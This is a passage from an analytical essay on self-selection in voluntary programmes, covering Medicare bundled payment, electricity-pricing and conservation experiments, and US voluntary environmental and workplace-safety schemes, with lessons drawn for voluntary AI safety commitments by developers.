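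Medicare's spending hardly changed, because the set price was close to what the old system would have cost and the hospitals kept the savings. An official evaluation of the first two years was inconclusive. According to Healthcare Dive, it estimated a net saving to Medicare of $17.4 million, with a range from a loss of $41.2 million to a gain of nearly $76 million.

Einav and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to estimate each hospital's claims under the old system and how bundled payment changed them. For the hospitals that later got a choice, claims would have averaged about $25,000 per episode under the old system, and bundled payment saved an average of about $250. This is well below $790, partly because these hospitals were in the cheaper areas and partly because the model gives lower estimates in general. The median saving was only $73, and a few hospitals that saved more than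 $1,000 pulled up the mean.

The hospitals' usual claims under the old system varied far more, with a standard deviation of about $5,000. Medicare's prices allowed for roughly half of that spread. So when a hospital decided whether to stay, the gap between its usual claims and its price was normally thousands of dollars, while changing its practices would normally save it tens or hundreds.

### The hospitals that stayed

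The next table compares the hospitals that stayed with those that left. It omits 23 leavers that the researchers could not follow through the whole period.

| | Stayed (73) | Left (183) |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims before the programme | $26,146 | $27,776 |
| Cut in claims while compulsory | $791 | $665 |
| Cut in claims for nursing facilities and similar care | $518 | $176 |
| Teaching hospitals | 4.3% | 16.1% |
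| For-profit hospitals | 26.6% | 12.5% |

The stayers were already about $1,600 cheaper before the programme began, which is twice its average effect. Anyone who compared members with non-members in the voluntary years alone could easily have attributed this existing difference to bundled payment. This is selection on levels, which means joining because one already meets the standard.

There was some selection on slopes too, since the stayers had also responded more. They cut total claims by $791, against $665 for the hospitals that left, but that difference could easily be chance. The difference in nursing-facility claims is more convincing, though still borderline. The cut in those claims averaged about $300 across both groups, weighted by the number of operations. An evaluator who had only the stayers' $518 and assumed that every hospital would do the same would have overstated the effect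 by about 70 per cent. For total claims, the overstatement would have been only about 11 per cent.

In the model, the correlation between a hospital's starting point and its response was weak (0.14) and could well have been zero. Interviews with hospital managers suggest why. Some said that earlier reforms had left them well placed to make changes, while others said that earlier reforms had left them less to improve.

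### A hospital that gains by doing nothing

Suppose a hospital's claims average $23,000 per operation under the old system, and Medicare sets its price at $25,000. If the hospital joins and changes nothing, it collects an extra $2,000 per operation, or $400,000 a year for 200 operations, ignoring the caps. Medicare pays that much more than before, and no patient gets different care.

A second hospital has the same $25,000 price, but its claims average $27,000. It could cut them by $2,000 through better physiotherapy and fewer nursing-home stays, at a cost of $1,000. If it joined and made these changes, its claims would only match the price, so it would receive no bonus and lose $1,000. It therefore stays out, and the voluntary programme enrols only the first hospital, which changes nothing.

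To judge whether this matters for society as a whole, Einav and colleagues add the benefit to patients to hospitals' profits, then subtract government spending. They hold the benefit to patients constant because the trial found no effect on quality. They count each dollar of spending as $1.15 because raising a dollar in tax also discourages some useful economic activity. The extra 15 cents is called the cost of public funds.

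As before, *b* is the set price, *λ* the hospital's claims under the old system and *e* the amount it cuts them. The model assumes that each further dollar of savings is harder to find than the last, in such a way that a hospital which cuts as far as is profitable spends half of what it saves on the effort. Its profit from joining then simplifies to

(*b* − *λ*) + *e*/2.

Government spending changes by *b* − *λ*. Subtracting 1.15 times that from the hospital's profit gives society's gain:

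*e*/2 − 0.15(*b* − *λ*).

The term *b* − *λ* has changed sign. A generous price encourages a hospital to join but makes its participation less worthwhile for everyone else. When the first invented hospital joins, society loses 0.15 × $2,000, or $300 per operation. Compelling the second to join would gain society $1,000 from better care and $300 from a $2,000 reduction in government spending, a total of $1,300. At the average saving of about $250, a hospital's participation stops being worthwhile once its windfall exceeds roughly $820 per operation.

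### Compulsory, voluntary and better-targeted versions

Einav and colleagues used the model to compare several versions of the programme at the hospitals that could choose whether to take part, in the first year they had that choice. All figures are per operation, and the last two columns give the change from the old system.

| Version | Operations covered | Medicare spending | Hospital profit | Gain to society |
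|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old payment system | 0% | $25,517 | 0 | 0 |
| Compulsory bundled payment | 100% | $23,659 | −$1,736 | $402 |
| Voluntary, with the actual prices | 38.8% | $25,055 | −$405 | $127 |
| Voluntary, same price for every hospital | 39.1% | $25,302 | −$157 | $91 |
| Voluntary, best feasible price for each hospital | 38.5% | $24,908 | −$551 | $150 |

The voluntary version was better than the old system, but it achieved less than a third of the gain from compulsion. Better prices would have helped a little. The best feasible prices, based on what Medicare could in principle know about each hospital's usual costs, would have raised the gain only to $150. Prices that perfectly tracked each hospital's claims, including chance fluctuations, would have raised it only to $155.

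Most of the $402 has nothing to do with better care. By 2018 Medicare's prices had fallen about $1,860 below what these hospitals would have claimed under the old system, a reduction worth $279 at 15 cents per dollar. The other $123 comes from hospitals changing what they did. The voluntary version's $127 divides into about $69 from lower spending and $58 from changed behaviour. The volunteers performed 39 per cent of the operations and delivered nearly half of the gain from changed behaviour that compulsion would have, which is slightly better than a random group of hospitals would have managed.

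Prices were so low that the model implies fewer than a quarter of operations took place at hospitals that stood to make money by staying. Puzzlingly, the hospitals that stayed performed 37 per cent of operations. On average they appear to have lost about $1,000 per operation, against about $2,200 for the leavers if they had stayed. Selection on levels here mostly means that the stayers had less to lose. Only some of them collected a windfall like the first invented hospital's.

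Something besides these sums must therefore have affected the decision, and the model has a separate term for it. It could be the cost of reorganising care, worry about unpredictable bills, or inertia. The estimate is very imprecise, but on average it weighs against joining by about $7,700 per operation. The table treats this as inertia and leaves it out of the gain to society. If it is a real cost, the voluntary version comes out far ahead, because hospitals with high costs can avoid them by leaving. A hidden cost of $7,700 on a $25,000 operation is hard to believe, but the case for compulsion is still weaker than the table suggests, because a much smaller cost would cancel its lead. Compulsion leads by $275 per operation, and the hospitals that left performed about 61 per cent of operations, so a real cost of about $450 per operation at those hospitals would be enough.

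### The working paper and the published paper

People sometimes cite this study for opposite conclusions because the result changed between versions. In the 2020 working paper by Einav and colleagues, the voluntary programme made society $179 per operation worse off than the old system, but in the version published in 2022 it made society $127 better off.

Most of the change comes from different estimates of the gap between prices and claims. The working paper had no claims from the voluntary period, so it projected them by assuming that an earlier decline would continue, and it used prices from the compulsory period. By that estimate, prices were only $85 below claims on average, and the hospitals that joined collected large windfalls. The published version used claims and prices from 2018. Claims had risen slightly instead of falling, and prices were lower than in the compulsory period,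 so the estimated overpayment was much smaller.

If the unexplained term is inertia, compulsion comes out ahead of the voluntary programme in both versions, by $393 in the first and $275 in the second. In both, starting points affected the choice much more than responses did. The published estimate is the better one to use, but the result changed sign with one more year of data, which is a reason not to rely heavily on "modest gain" either.

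Later official figures add to the doubt. In the published model, the voluntary programme saved Medicare about $460 per operation in 2018. But *10 years after CMS' first mandatory bundled payment model*, in Becker's, reports that the programme lost Medicare money over its first five years, and that the losses came largely from the voluntary participants. Those figures cover more years than the model does, and they seem more consistent with the windfalls in the working paper.

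### Medicare's return to compulsion

In a 2021 rule, CMS extended the programme to the end of 2024, dropped the volunteers and the smallest and most rural hospitals, and made participation compulsory again for the hospitals that remained (*Sixth Annual Report CJR Evaluation*). Over the next two evaluation years, the programme saved Medicare an estimated $112.7 million, or about $1,142 per episode.

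The turnaround may not be due to compulsion, because CMS changed the prices at the same time. CMS's *CJR Seventh Evaluation Report Executive Summary* reports that it began to base prices on the latest year of claims instead of three years, and to correct them afterwards for market trends. Either change could have reduced overpayment without any change in who took part.

In 2026 CMS proposed to extend the programme nationwide. The American Hospital Association (2026) asked it to let every hospital choose whether to take part, arguing that this would give hospitals a better chance of success. A trade association could be expected to ask for this whatever the merits, since hospitals with a choice can decline prices that would lose them money. CMS disagreed, and most hospitals will have to take part from January 2028 (CMS, 2026). CMS says the original programme saved more than $100 million, but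 that figure seems to reflect the later compulsory years and leave out the earlier losses.

### From hospitals to AI developers

The finding most relevant to AI is that those who opt in may be the ones for whom joining changes little. This happened among hospitals because their starting points varied widely and they responded only slightly to the programme. AI developers' starting points probably vary widely too, judging by the White House signatories' scores, but nobody has measured how much signing changed any of them.

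The hospital results are also a reason not to assume that the most careful developers have the least left to improve. The earlier example of ten developers made that assumption for simplicity, but it would have been misleading for the hospitals.

Much of the rest does not carry over to AI. Nearly all the waste in Medicare's voluntary programme came from paying some hospitals too much, whereas a developer that signs a safety commitment and changes nothing costs taxpayers almost nothing. The danger is that the developer could get credit it hasn't earned, and a government counting signatures could conclude that it needs no law. The 15-cent charge in the hospital calculation doesn't measure these risks. AI also has nothing like Medicare's claims data, which recorded the outcome in dollars for every hospital, including those that left.

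Sample size also matters. Even with 647 hospitals in the areas with the new payment and 769 in the others, the researchers could not tell whether the stayers had cut their total claims by more than the leavers. The White House accord of September 2026 has six signatories, too few for any statistical method to estimate an average response with anything close to the confidence of the hospital study.

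The hospitals were also not racing one another, so when one left the programme, others nearby could carry on much as before. Einav and colleagues checked whether doctors began to send costlier patients to the hospitals that had left and found no clear evidence of it in the first year, so they could treat each hospital's decision separately and add up the results. Among competing AI developers, one company's exit could make it harder for the rest to stay.

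## Do the participants who would do most good choose to join?

Medicare's hospitals decided whether to stay based mainly on their usual bills, and much less on their ability to improve. Other settings could be different. Economists have investigated this with field experiments that randomly vary whether people are paid to join, whether they have to sign up or start out enrolled, or whether contracts go to the keenest bidders. The participants were households and farmers, which are very different from AI companies, but the experiments help explain when the people who volunteer are the ones who would do most good.

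### A payment for switching

Most households pay the same price for electricity at every hour, although it costs far more to supply when demand peaks. Raising the price at those times reduces waste, but only if households respond.

Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2021), in *Selection on Welfare Gains*, offered such a plan to 970 households in Yokohama, Japan. The usual price was 26 cents per kilowatt-hour. The new plan charged 21 cents for most of the day, 45 cents during a three-hour peak, and $1 during the peak on 28 days when supply was especially tight. Each household received an estimate of what it would gain or lose in a year if it switched without changing its electricity use, and about half stood to gain. The study also offered 502 randomly chosen households about $60 to switch.

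The share of households that switched was 30.8 per cent without the payment and 47.6 per cent with it. Households that would save money without changing anything were more likely to switch (selection on levels), but for each extra $10 they stood to save this way, their cut in summer use was about 11 watt-hours smaller in each peak hour. Risk-averse households cut their use more but were less willing to switch.

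Among households that were alike in these respects, however, those most willing to switch also cut their use the most. Ito and colleagues could establish this because the $60 payment was assigned at random. The two groups were otherwise alike, so any difference in their average use came from the roughly 17 per cent of households that switched only because of the payment. If the group offered the payment used 17 watt-hours less per household, for example, those extra switchers must have cut about 100 each on average. Their actual cuts were an estimated 103 watt-hours per peak hour in summer and 76 in winter. Households that would have switched without the payment cut their use by considerably more.

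### The household that is just willing to join

Imagine lining up otherwise similar households from the most to the least willing to switch, and giving each a position *p* between 0 and 1. The *marginal treatment effect* is the average effect of the plan on the households at a given position:

MTE(*p*) = E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | *U* = *p*],

where *Y*₁ is a household's electricity use on the new plan, *Y*₀ its use on the old one, and *U* its place in the line. If 30.8 per cent of households join, the household at 0.308 is indifferent between joining and staying out. A slightly larger payment would bring it in, so the marginal treatment effect at 0.308 is the effect on the next recruit.

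In the simplest version of the estimate, the summer effect is linear in *p*, at −222 + 304*p* watt-hours per peak hour. Averaging it over different ranges of *p* gives the following.

| Households | Position | Average change in use (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch without payment | 0 to 0.308 | −175 |
| Switch only for $60 | 0.308 to 0.476 | −103 |
| Stay out even for $60 | 0.476 to 1 | about 0 |
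| All households | 0 to 1 | −70 |

The effect on unpaid joiners is two and a half times the average effect. The last two rows need caution, because the households that stayed out were never observed under the new price. The equivalent line for winter implies that the most reluctant households would use *more* electricity when the price rose, which is hard to believe. Ito and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve, which relies on different assumptions, and the response again shrank towards zero as reluctance grew.

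A regulator deciding whether to recruit further needs to know about the households that would join next, which may be quite different from those already in the scheme. If a household needs exactly $60 to switch, then without the payment it would be $60 worse off on the new plan, counting both its bill and its dislike of the plan. The payment just moves money from the supplier to the household, so recruiting this household benefits society only if the switch is worth more than $60 to the supplier.

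More generally, let *P* be the share of households that join at payment *z*, and *W*(*P*) the gain to society from the household that is just willing to join. An extra dollar of payment then changes the total gain by

(d*P*/d*z*) × *W*(*P*).

A higher payment brings in more households, so raising it is worthwhile as long as *W*(*P*) is positive. In Yokohama, each additional household recruited disliked the plan more than the previous one and cut its own use by less, so recruiting more households eventually brought no further gain.

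The next table gives the gains per year. The top two rows come from the experiment, and the rest are simulations based on it.

| Policy | Take-up | Gain per joiner | Gain per household offered the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 30.8% | $60.2 | $18.0 |
| $60 for everyone | 47.6% | $47.9 | $23.2 |
| Best single payment | 43.9% | $53.8 | $23.7 |
| Best payments based on past electricity use | 42.0% | $66.9 | $28.1 |
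| Best payments based on all known traits | 44.1% | $75.1 | $33.1 |
| Everyone on the new plan | 100% | $5.5 | $5.5 |

The best single payment is a little under $60 (about $47 if take-up rises evenly with the payment), but it barely improves on $60. Varying the payment by household helps much more, because the supplier can offer more to households that would respond strongly but are reluctant to join. A later Japanese experiment with rebates, described in the section on mixed schemes, takes this idea further.

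Mandatory enrolment does badly here because Ito and colleagues count a household's dislike of the plan as a real cost. They calculate that a mandate would beat the best targeted payments only if it reduced that cost by more than $27.6 per customer per year. A mandate did best in the Medicare simulation, where the researchers treated hospitals' unexplained reluctance as inertia and did not count it as a cost. Much of the two studies' disagreement about mandates may therefore come from how they interpret reluctance, which neither observed directly.

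All 970 households had already volunteered for an experiment, attracted by free equipment and about $200. They resembled a random sample of the city in income and electricity use, but they may have been unusually interested in their bills.

### Enrolment by default

People may not sign up for something because they decided against it or because they never thought about it. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) examines an experiment that helps to separate these two reasons. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a Californian electricity company, invited some randomly chosen customers to join a new pricing plan and told others that they would be on the plan unless they opted out. Enrolment by default falls between opt-in and assigned participation, since customers are enrolled without choosing to join but can refuse.

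Some customers got a plan that charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour between 4 and 7 pm on twelve days each summer. Others got one that charged 27 cents during those hours on every working day. The standard rate was about 9 cents, rising to 18 for heavier users. The company recruited volunteers with two mailed packets, door notices and a two-month telephone campaign, and about 20 per cent joined. Over 95 per cent of the customers enrolled by default were on the new prices when they took effect. Of those on the 75-cent plan, 89 per cent were still on it at the end of the second summer, excluding people who had moved house.

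More than 70 per cent of customers were therefore what Fowlie and colleagues call passive. They would not have volunteered, but they stayed when the company enrolled them. Nobody can identify these customers individually, but researchers can estimate their average response by comparing the group invited to sign up with the group enrolled automatically. Both groups include people who would sign up if asked and people who would refuse in any case, so the difference in electricity use between the groups comes from the passive customers. This assumes that the keen customers respond equally whether they sign up or are enrolled.

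Passive customers cut their peak use by about half as much as volunteers. Suppose, in round numbers, that each volunteer cuts one unit. If 100 customers are invited to opt in, 20 join and cut 20 units. If 100 are enrolled by default, the same 20 cut 20 units and 75 passive customers cut another 37.5, for a total of 57.5. The average cut per participant drops from 1 to about 0.6, but the total nearly triples. If the aim is to reduce peak demand, comparing the two schemes by their effect per participant would lead to the wrong choice. The passive customers also seem to have improved with practice. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the 2017 version of *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* reports that customers enrolled by default became increasingly responsive.

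The Sacramento result is more encouraging about non-volunteers than the Yokohama study, in which the households that stayed out would apparently have done almost nothing. Sacramento deserves more weight on this point because its non-volunteers actually faced the new prices. But the prices and customers differed, so both estimates could be right.

The reasons for staying out may also have differed. In Sacramento, participation had very little to do with how much a customer stood to save. Fowlie and colleagues think inattention explains this better than the trouble of switching does, and that ignoring the offer may have been reasonable because the sums were small. Sacramento's leaflets mentioned saving money only in general terms, whereas every Yokohama household received its own estimate, and those estimates predicted who switched. People seem able to choose based on their likely gain only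 if they know what it is and care enough to look.

### Auctions, lotteries and an offer that almost nobody refused

The electricity experiments estimate how volunteers differ from everyone else. *Private Information and the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies in Malawi* (Jack 2013) could compare the two directly, because one group of farmers competed for a contract while another got the same contract by lottery.

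Under the contract from the World Agroforestry Centre, an international research organisation, each farmer received 50 seedlings to plant on half an acre. The Centre counted the living trees after six months and after one, two and three years. According to *Improving the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies Through Self-Selection in Malawi*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, farmers earned 60 kwacha (43 US cents) for each living tree at each count. A farmer who kept all 50 alive for three years would earn 12,000 kwacha, or about $85.

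In the auction, 228 farmers each wrote down the lowest total payment they would accept for a contract. The organisation took the lowest bids that its budget could cover and paid every winner the same price, equal to the lowest rejected bid. A farmer who bid above their true minimum couldn't raise the price they would get if they won, and risked losing a contract worth having. The price was 12,000 kwacha, and 85 farmers won. The organisation then offered 205 other farmers a contract at that price and drew 91 at random from those who accepted.

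After three years, the auction winners each had about five more living trees out of 50 than the lottery winners, or a third more. Both groups earned the same amount per tree, so the difference presumably comes from who held the contracts. Averaged over all four counts, the gap was 3.9 trees, and the statistical evidence for it is borderline. Each surviving tree cost the organisation $8.44 under the auction and $10.95 under the lottery, mainly because training and monitoring a farmer cost the same however many trees survived. This is a saving of 23 per cent relative to the lottery's cost. Jack reports it as 30 per cent, which is relative to the auction's cost.

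All but one of the 205 farmers who received the plain offer accepted it, although only 37 per cent of the bidders had won a contract at that price. Jack notes that standard theory does not predict such a large discrepancy. It may have arisen partly because farmers who accepted and let every tree die paid no penalty. Although participation was voluntary in both groups, only the auction sorted the farmers.

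The bidders' private knowledge also became less useful over time. In Jack's simulations, choosing farmers by a few weighted survey answers did much worse than the auction after six months but came much closer after three years. If the organisation had had a full set of survey answers and known how each related to tree survival, it could have chosen better than the auction did even at the start. Farmers apparently knew more about what the trees would cost them in the short term than later on.

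### Paying for forests that owners would have kept

In Malawi, low costs were a good sign because few farmers plant trees without encouragement. But when a programme pays owners *not* to cut down trees, those with the lowest costs include people who never meant to cut any, so it may pay them for what they would have done anyway.

Jack and Jayachandran (2019), in *Self-selection into payments for ecosystem services programs*, agree that this is a danger but point out that the hassle of joining also affects who takes part. In their invented example, each landholder who conserves is paid 5, and conservation that would not otherwise have happened is worth 10. If joining is effortless, ten landholders join, five of whom would have conserved anyway, so the programme pays out 50 for a benefit of 50. The table shows the result when joining involves some trouble, such as meetings or paperwork.

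| Who finds joining most trouble | Joiners | Joiners who change what they do | Benefit per unit paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since joining is effortless | 10 | 50% | 1.0 |
| No particular group | 6 | 17% | 0.3 |
| Those for whom conserving is costly | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Those for whom conserving is cheap | 9 | 56% | 1.1 |

Hassle makes things worse even when it is the same for everyone. An owner who would have conserved anyway keeps the whole payment and can put up with some paperwork, but a small nuisance can keep out an owner who has little left over after giving up income to conserve. Hassle helps only in the last row, where it mostly discourages owners who would have conserved anyway. Even there, landholders and the environment together gain less than they would if joining were effortless, because those who join bear the hassle.

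A Ugandan programme seems to have been closest to the last row, by luck. It offered forest owners in 60 randomly chosen villages $28 per hectare to leave their trees standing, and about a third of the owners joined. Villages with the programme lost 4.2 per cent of their tree cover, against 9.1 per cent in villages without it. About a third of owners in the villages without the programme lost no tree cover overall, and if only owners like these had joined, the programme would have achieved nothing.

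The difficulty of joining may have helped select the owners who would do most good. Some owners found the contract complicated or feared that it was a trick to take their land. Owners who had signed a written contract before were 10 percentage points more likely to join, and owners like them tended to clear more forest, perhaps because their earlier contracts were with timber dealers. Unfamiliar paperwork therefore kept out some owners whom the programme did not need to pay. Jack and Jayachandran suggest that designers could use paperwork this way deliberately, but the designers would first have to know which owners it would deter.

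### Would the right AI developers volunteer?

Self-selection worked best in these experiments when participants knew their own costs, when those with low costs would also do most good, and when the programme did not reward people for what they would have done anyway. AI developers probably meet the first condition in part. A developer knows better than any regulator how far its testing falls short of a proposed standard and what it would cost to catch up. It knows much less about what safeguards will cost for a model it has not yet trained. If developers are like the Malawian farmers in this respect, their willingness to sign is more informative when a commitment covers the coming months than when it is meant to last for years.

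Developers also have lawyers and policy staff, so few would join a regime through inattention. Default enrolment would probably raise take-up much less among them than it did in Sacramento. It could still be useful, because a developer that wanted to stay out would have to refuse openly, and nobody could think it simply hadn't been invited.

The developers with the lowest costs are much less likely to be the ones that would do the most good. In Yokohama, the price connected the two, because a household that used less at the peak saved money for both itself and the supplier. Safety commitments have no such price. Most of the harm that a careless developer could prevent would fall on other people, while the developer would pay for the delay and the extra staff. The developers that could join at the lowest cost are therefore likely to be those that already do most of what the commitment requires.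 But nobody has measured how developers' costs relate to the harm they could prevent, so this conclusion rests on reasoning about incentives and could be wrong about particular companies.

The condition about rewards is mostly unmet too. The Malawian organisation paid for living trees, whereas a company gets much of the public credit for a safety commitment on the day it signs. The Malawian farmers' response to a contract without penalties suggests that nearly everyone might sign such a commitment, in which case signing would be very little evidence that a company intends to act.

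Making it harder to join, with long applications and detailed disclosures up front, could easily keep out the companies that would do most good by joining. A developer with a large safety team can fill in the forms without much trouble, while one without such a team would struggle with them and probably has more to change. That outcome is the worst row of the landholder example. It would be better to make joining easy, for instance with standard templates and free testing, and to withhold credit until an outside evaluator confirms that the developer did something new.

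## What have voluntary industry programmes achieved, compared with inspections assigned by lot?

Companies may not volunteer for the same reasons as households and farmers, because they also have to consider lawyers, rivals and reputations. Over the past few decades, thousands of American companies have joined programmes meant to reduce pollution or make workplaces safer. Researchers and government auditors have studied four of these programmes closely enough to show which companies joined and what happened afterwards.

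| Programme | What members promised | Who joined | Penalty for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50, 1991–1995 | To help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals, with no set amount per company | About 1,300 companies, or 17% of those invited | None |
| Responsible Care, from 1989 | To adopt over 100 management practices, with no emission limits | About 130 of 1,500 chemical producers in 1990 | Expulsion, which the industry had not used when researchers studied it |
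| Climate Challenge, 1995–2000 | To meet carbon goals that each utility chose for itself, and report yearly | Utilities with about 60% of the sector's carbon emissions | None |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | To run better safety systems than the law requires | Over 2,200 worksites in 2009 | Removal from the programme |

### The 33/50 programme

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) named its voluntary 33/50 programme after its targets of cutting national releases of 17 chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. It wrote to chief executives in waves, starting with the 600 companies that released the most. A company that joined received a certificate and a mention in the EPA's reports, and could leave at any time. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50 per cent target in 1994, a year early.

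The EPA measured these cuts from 1988, three years before anyone could join 33/50, so the total includes any made before then. Factories had also been required since 1987 to report their toxic emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, and the first figures came out shortly before the programme began. Companies may have cut their emissions because of the bad publicity, whether or not they joined.

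*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) reports how much several groups of companies and plants cut pollution between 1991 and 1995.

| Group | Cut by those that joined | Cut by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Companies listed on the stock market | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All plants of companies that joined | 52.3% | 39.5% |
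| Plants of listed companies that joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Across all companies, those that joined the programme did 11 percentage points better than those that did not, but among listed companies there was no gap. The programme's apparent success therefore depends on which companies are compared, even before any correction for selection.

Researchers who did correct for selection disagree about whether the programme worked. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and concluded that it did. They also found that companies joined for public recognition and to avoid possible legal liabilities and regulatory costs. Innes and Sam (2008) also concluded that the programme worked, as did a 2009 draft of Bi and Khanna (2012), which looked at individual plants. Three other studies found no effect.

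Vidovic and Khanna tried to avoid the problem by studying plants owned by companies that had already joined. The EPA gave its certificates to companies, so a plant gained little public credit by making its own commitment, yet 126 of the 2,034 plants in their sample did so. If the programme itself reduced emissions, those 126 should have cut theirs more than similar plants without their own commitments. Vidovic and Khanna concluded that they had not.

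Vidovic and Khanna's conclusion is stronger than their results support. In their first model, joining lowers a plant's emissions by about 43 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 75 per cent lower to 29 per cent higher. Another of their three models shows a statistically significant cut. Effects that large are hard to believe when the raw cuts differed by less than 4 percentage points, so the study probably couldn't measure the effect of joining well. The comparison would also miss any cuts that head office ordered at every plant. However, when Vidovic and Khanna repeated the analysis with 8,583 plants, ignoring whether the parent company had joined, they again found no detectable effect. Nobody seems to have shown convincingly that 33/50 caused the decline, but the programme may still have achieved something.

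### Responsible Care and the value of a label

The chemical industry started Responsible Care to repair its reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990, 58 per cent of Americans viewed the industry unfavourably, up from 40 per cent a decade earlier. People who did not live near a chemical plant made little distinction between companies. The industry's main trade association therefore made the programme a condition of membership.

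Members graded their own progress each year and sent the association a form signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check it. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxics Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for the size and type of each plant. They also measured how well known the companies were by asking business students in New York which names they recognised. Members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than similar companies in the same line of business.

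After 1990, companies outside the programme sped up their yearly emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. Members also improved more slowly on another measure, which compares each company with its sector's average, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies.

This selection differs from that in Medicare's hospital programme, where the hospitals that stayed were already cheaper. Here the members had more to improve and still didn't improve faster. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties. A company with a poor record is more likely to face lawsuits and protests, so it gains more from a respectable label. As long as nobody expels members, it can have the label without improving.

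The choice can be written down simply. Let *B* be what the label is worth to a company, *C* the cost of doing what the label implies, and *q* the chance that the association catches and expels a member that only pretends. A sincere member gains *B* − *C* and a pretender expects (1 − *q*)*B*, so pretending pays whenever

*C* > *qB*.

If the label is worth 5 and the work costs 2, a company will do the work only if the chance of expulsion is above 40 per cent. If no company is ever expelled, pretending is more profitable than doing the work, however little the work costs. Raising the value of the label doesn't change that, and it makes joining more attractive to pretenders.

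King and Lenox's results are better evidence that Responsible Care's members shirked than that the programme attracted shirkers. Most of the companies had joined the trade association before the programme existed, so they had not chosen it for the label, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. They note that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. They also had no data on accidents, which several of the programme's codes were meant to prevent.

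### Climate Challenge and the threat of regulation

Electric utilities were worried about regulation, a more specific concern than reputation. In 1993 the Clinton administration promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and it was considering tradable emission permits. The utilities' trade associations negotiated Climate Challenge with the Department of Energy as a voluntary alternative. The department advertised that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

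Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, worked out when such a bargain makes sense. Suppose that a voluntary agreement would prevent a law, that the law would require a cut of *a*ₘ, and that it would otherwise pass with probability *p*. A company will agree to a voluntary cut *a* as long as

*C*(*a*) ≤ *p* × *C*(*a*ₘ),

where *C* is the cost of cutting emissions. (In their model a voluntary cut can also cost less than a compulsory one of the same size, because the company chooses its own methods.)

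In an invented example, a law would require a company to cut 100 tons, and cutting *a* tons costs 1,000*a*² dollars because each further ton is harder to cut. The law would then cost the company $10 million. If the chance of the law is 30 per cent, the company would spend up to $3 million to avoid it, enough to cut about 55 tons. That is more than the 30 tons that waiting for the law would cut on average. If the chance is 5 per cent, the company would offer at most 22 tons, and if there is no chance, it would offer nothing.

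The 55 tons is the most the company would accept, and a regulator with little bargaining power might get much less. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could leave the environment better or worse off, depending on how strong the threat is and who has more bargaining power. Agreements with many companies face a further difficulty, because each company would prefer the others to make the effort.

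*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) examined 132 large utilities. Sixty-two signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 signed later, and 49 never did. The early signers fit the theory well. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, spent more on dealings with regulators, and were more likely to belong to the main trade association. They had also invested more in controlling air pollution.

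Late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than even the utilities that stayed out. By then, joining had become a way to avoid bad publicity. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on its list of the country's worst polluters, partly for not taking part. The programme had already announced large pledges, so one more member that did little would hardly damage its image.

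Early joiners went on to have significantly lower carbon emissions per unit of electricity than utilities that stayed out, but late joiners did not. Participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants.

The contrast between early and late joiners is plausible, but the size of the early joiners' advantage is suspicious. Delmas and Montes-Sancho calculate that an average utility which joined early would have gone from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000. This is a fall of 70 per cent, not the 14.1 per cent they report, which seems to be a yearly average over five years. A 70 per cent fall is implausible because few utilities could cut that much so quickly without replacing most of their fossil-fuel plants. The analysis also uses emission rates only from 1996 onwards, with none from before the programme, so some of the gap may have existed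 already.

The AI companies that signed the White House commitments first also scored higher than those that signed next. This may be because they were under more political pressure or because they had already done more before signing. Both were true of the utilities that signed early.

A threat of regulation can also hide the effect of the programme it produces. If every utility fears a law, those that stay out may cut their emissions too, and comparing them with participants would show no effect. Some voluntary programmes also depend on a promise from the government. In 1995 German industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from their 1990 level within ten years, and in return the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* examines cases in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands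 and France, and concludes that such deals work where regulators can credibly commit to them, which is harder where power is divided. An American agency cannot promise what Congress will do, and neither can a White House that offers AI developers a voluntary accord in place of a law.

### Exemption from inspection

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, exempts worksites in its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) from programmed inspections. These are inspections that OSHA schedules in advance rather than in response to a complaint or an accident. By 2009, according to EHS Today, the sites in the programme employed more than 800,000 people.

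Attracting workplaces that are already safe would be an advantage here, even if none of them changes anything, because OSHA could leave them alone and its inspectors would have more time for the dangerous ones. But that only works if OSHA admits the right sites and removes those that get worse. It visits members periodically and reviews their annual self-evaluations.

Two government audits found that OSHA was not doing this reliably. The first was published in 2009 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO checked the files of 30 member sites where workers had died between 2003 and 2008 and found no record that the regional VPP staff had done anything in response. At one site, inspectors had found seven serious violations related to a death. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that about 12 per cent of members had injury rates above their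 industry's average, and that one had a rate four times the average.

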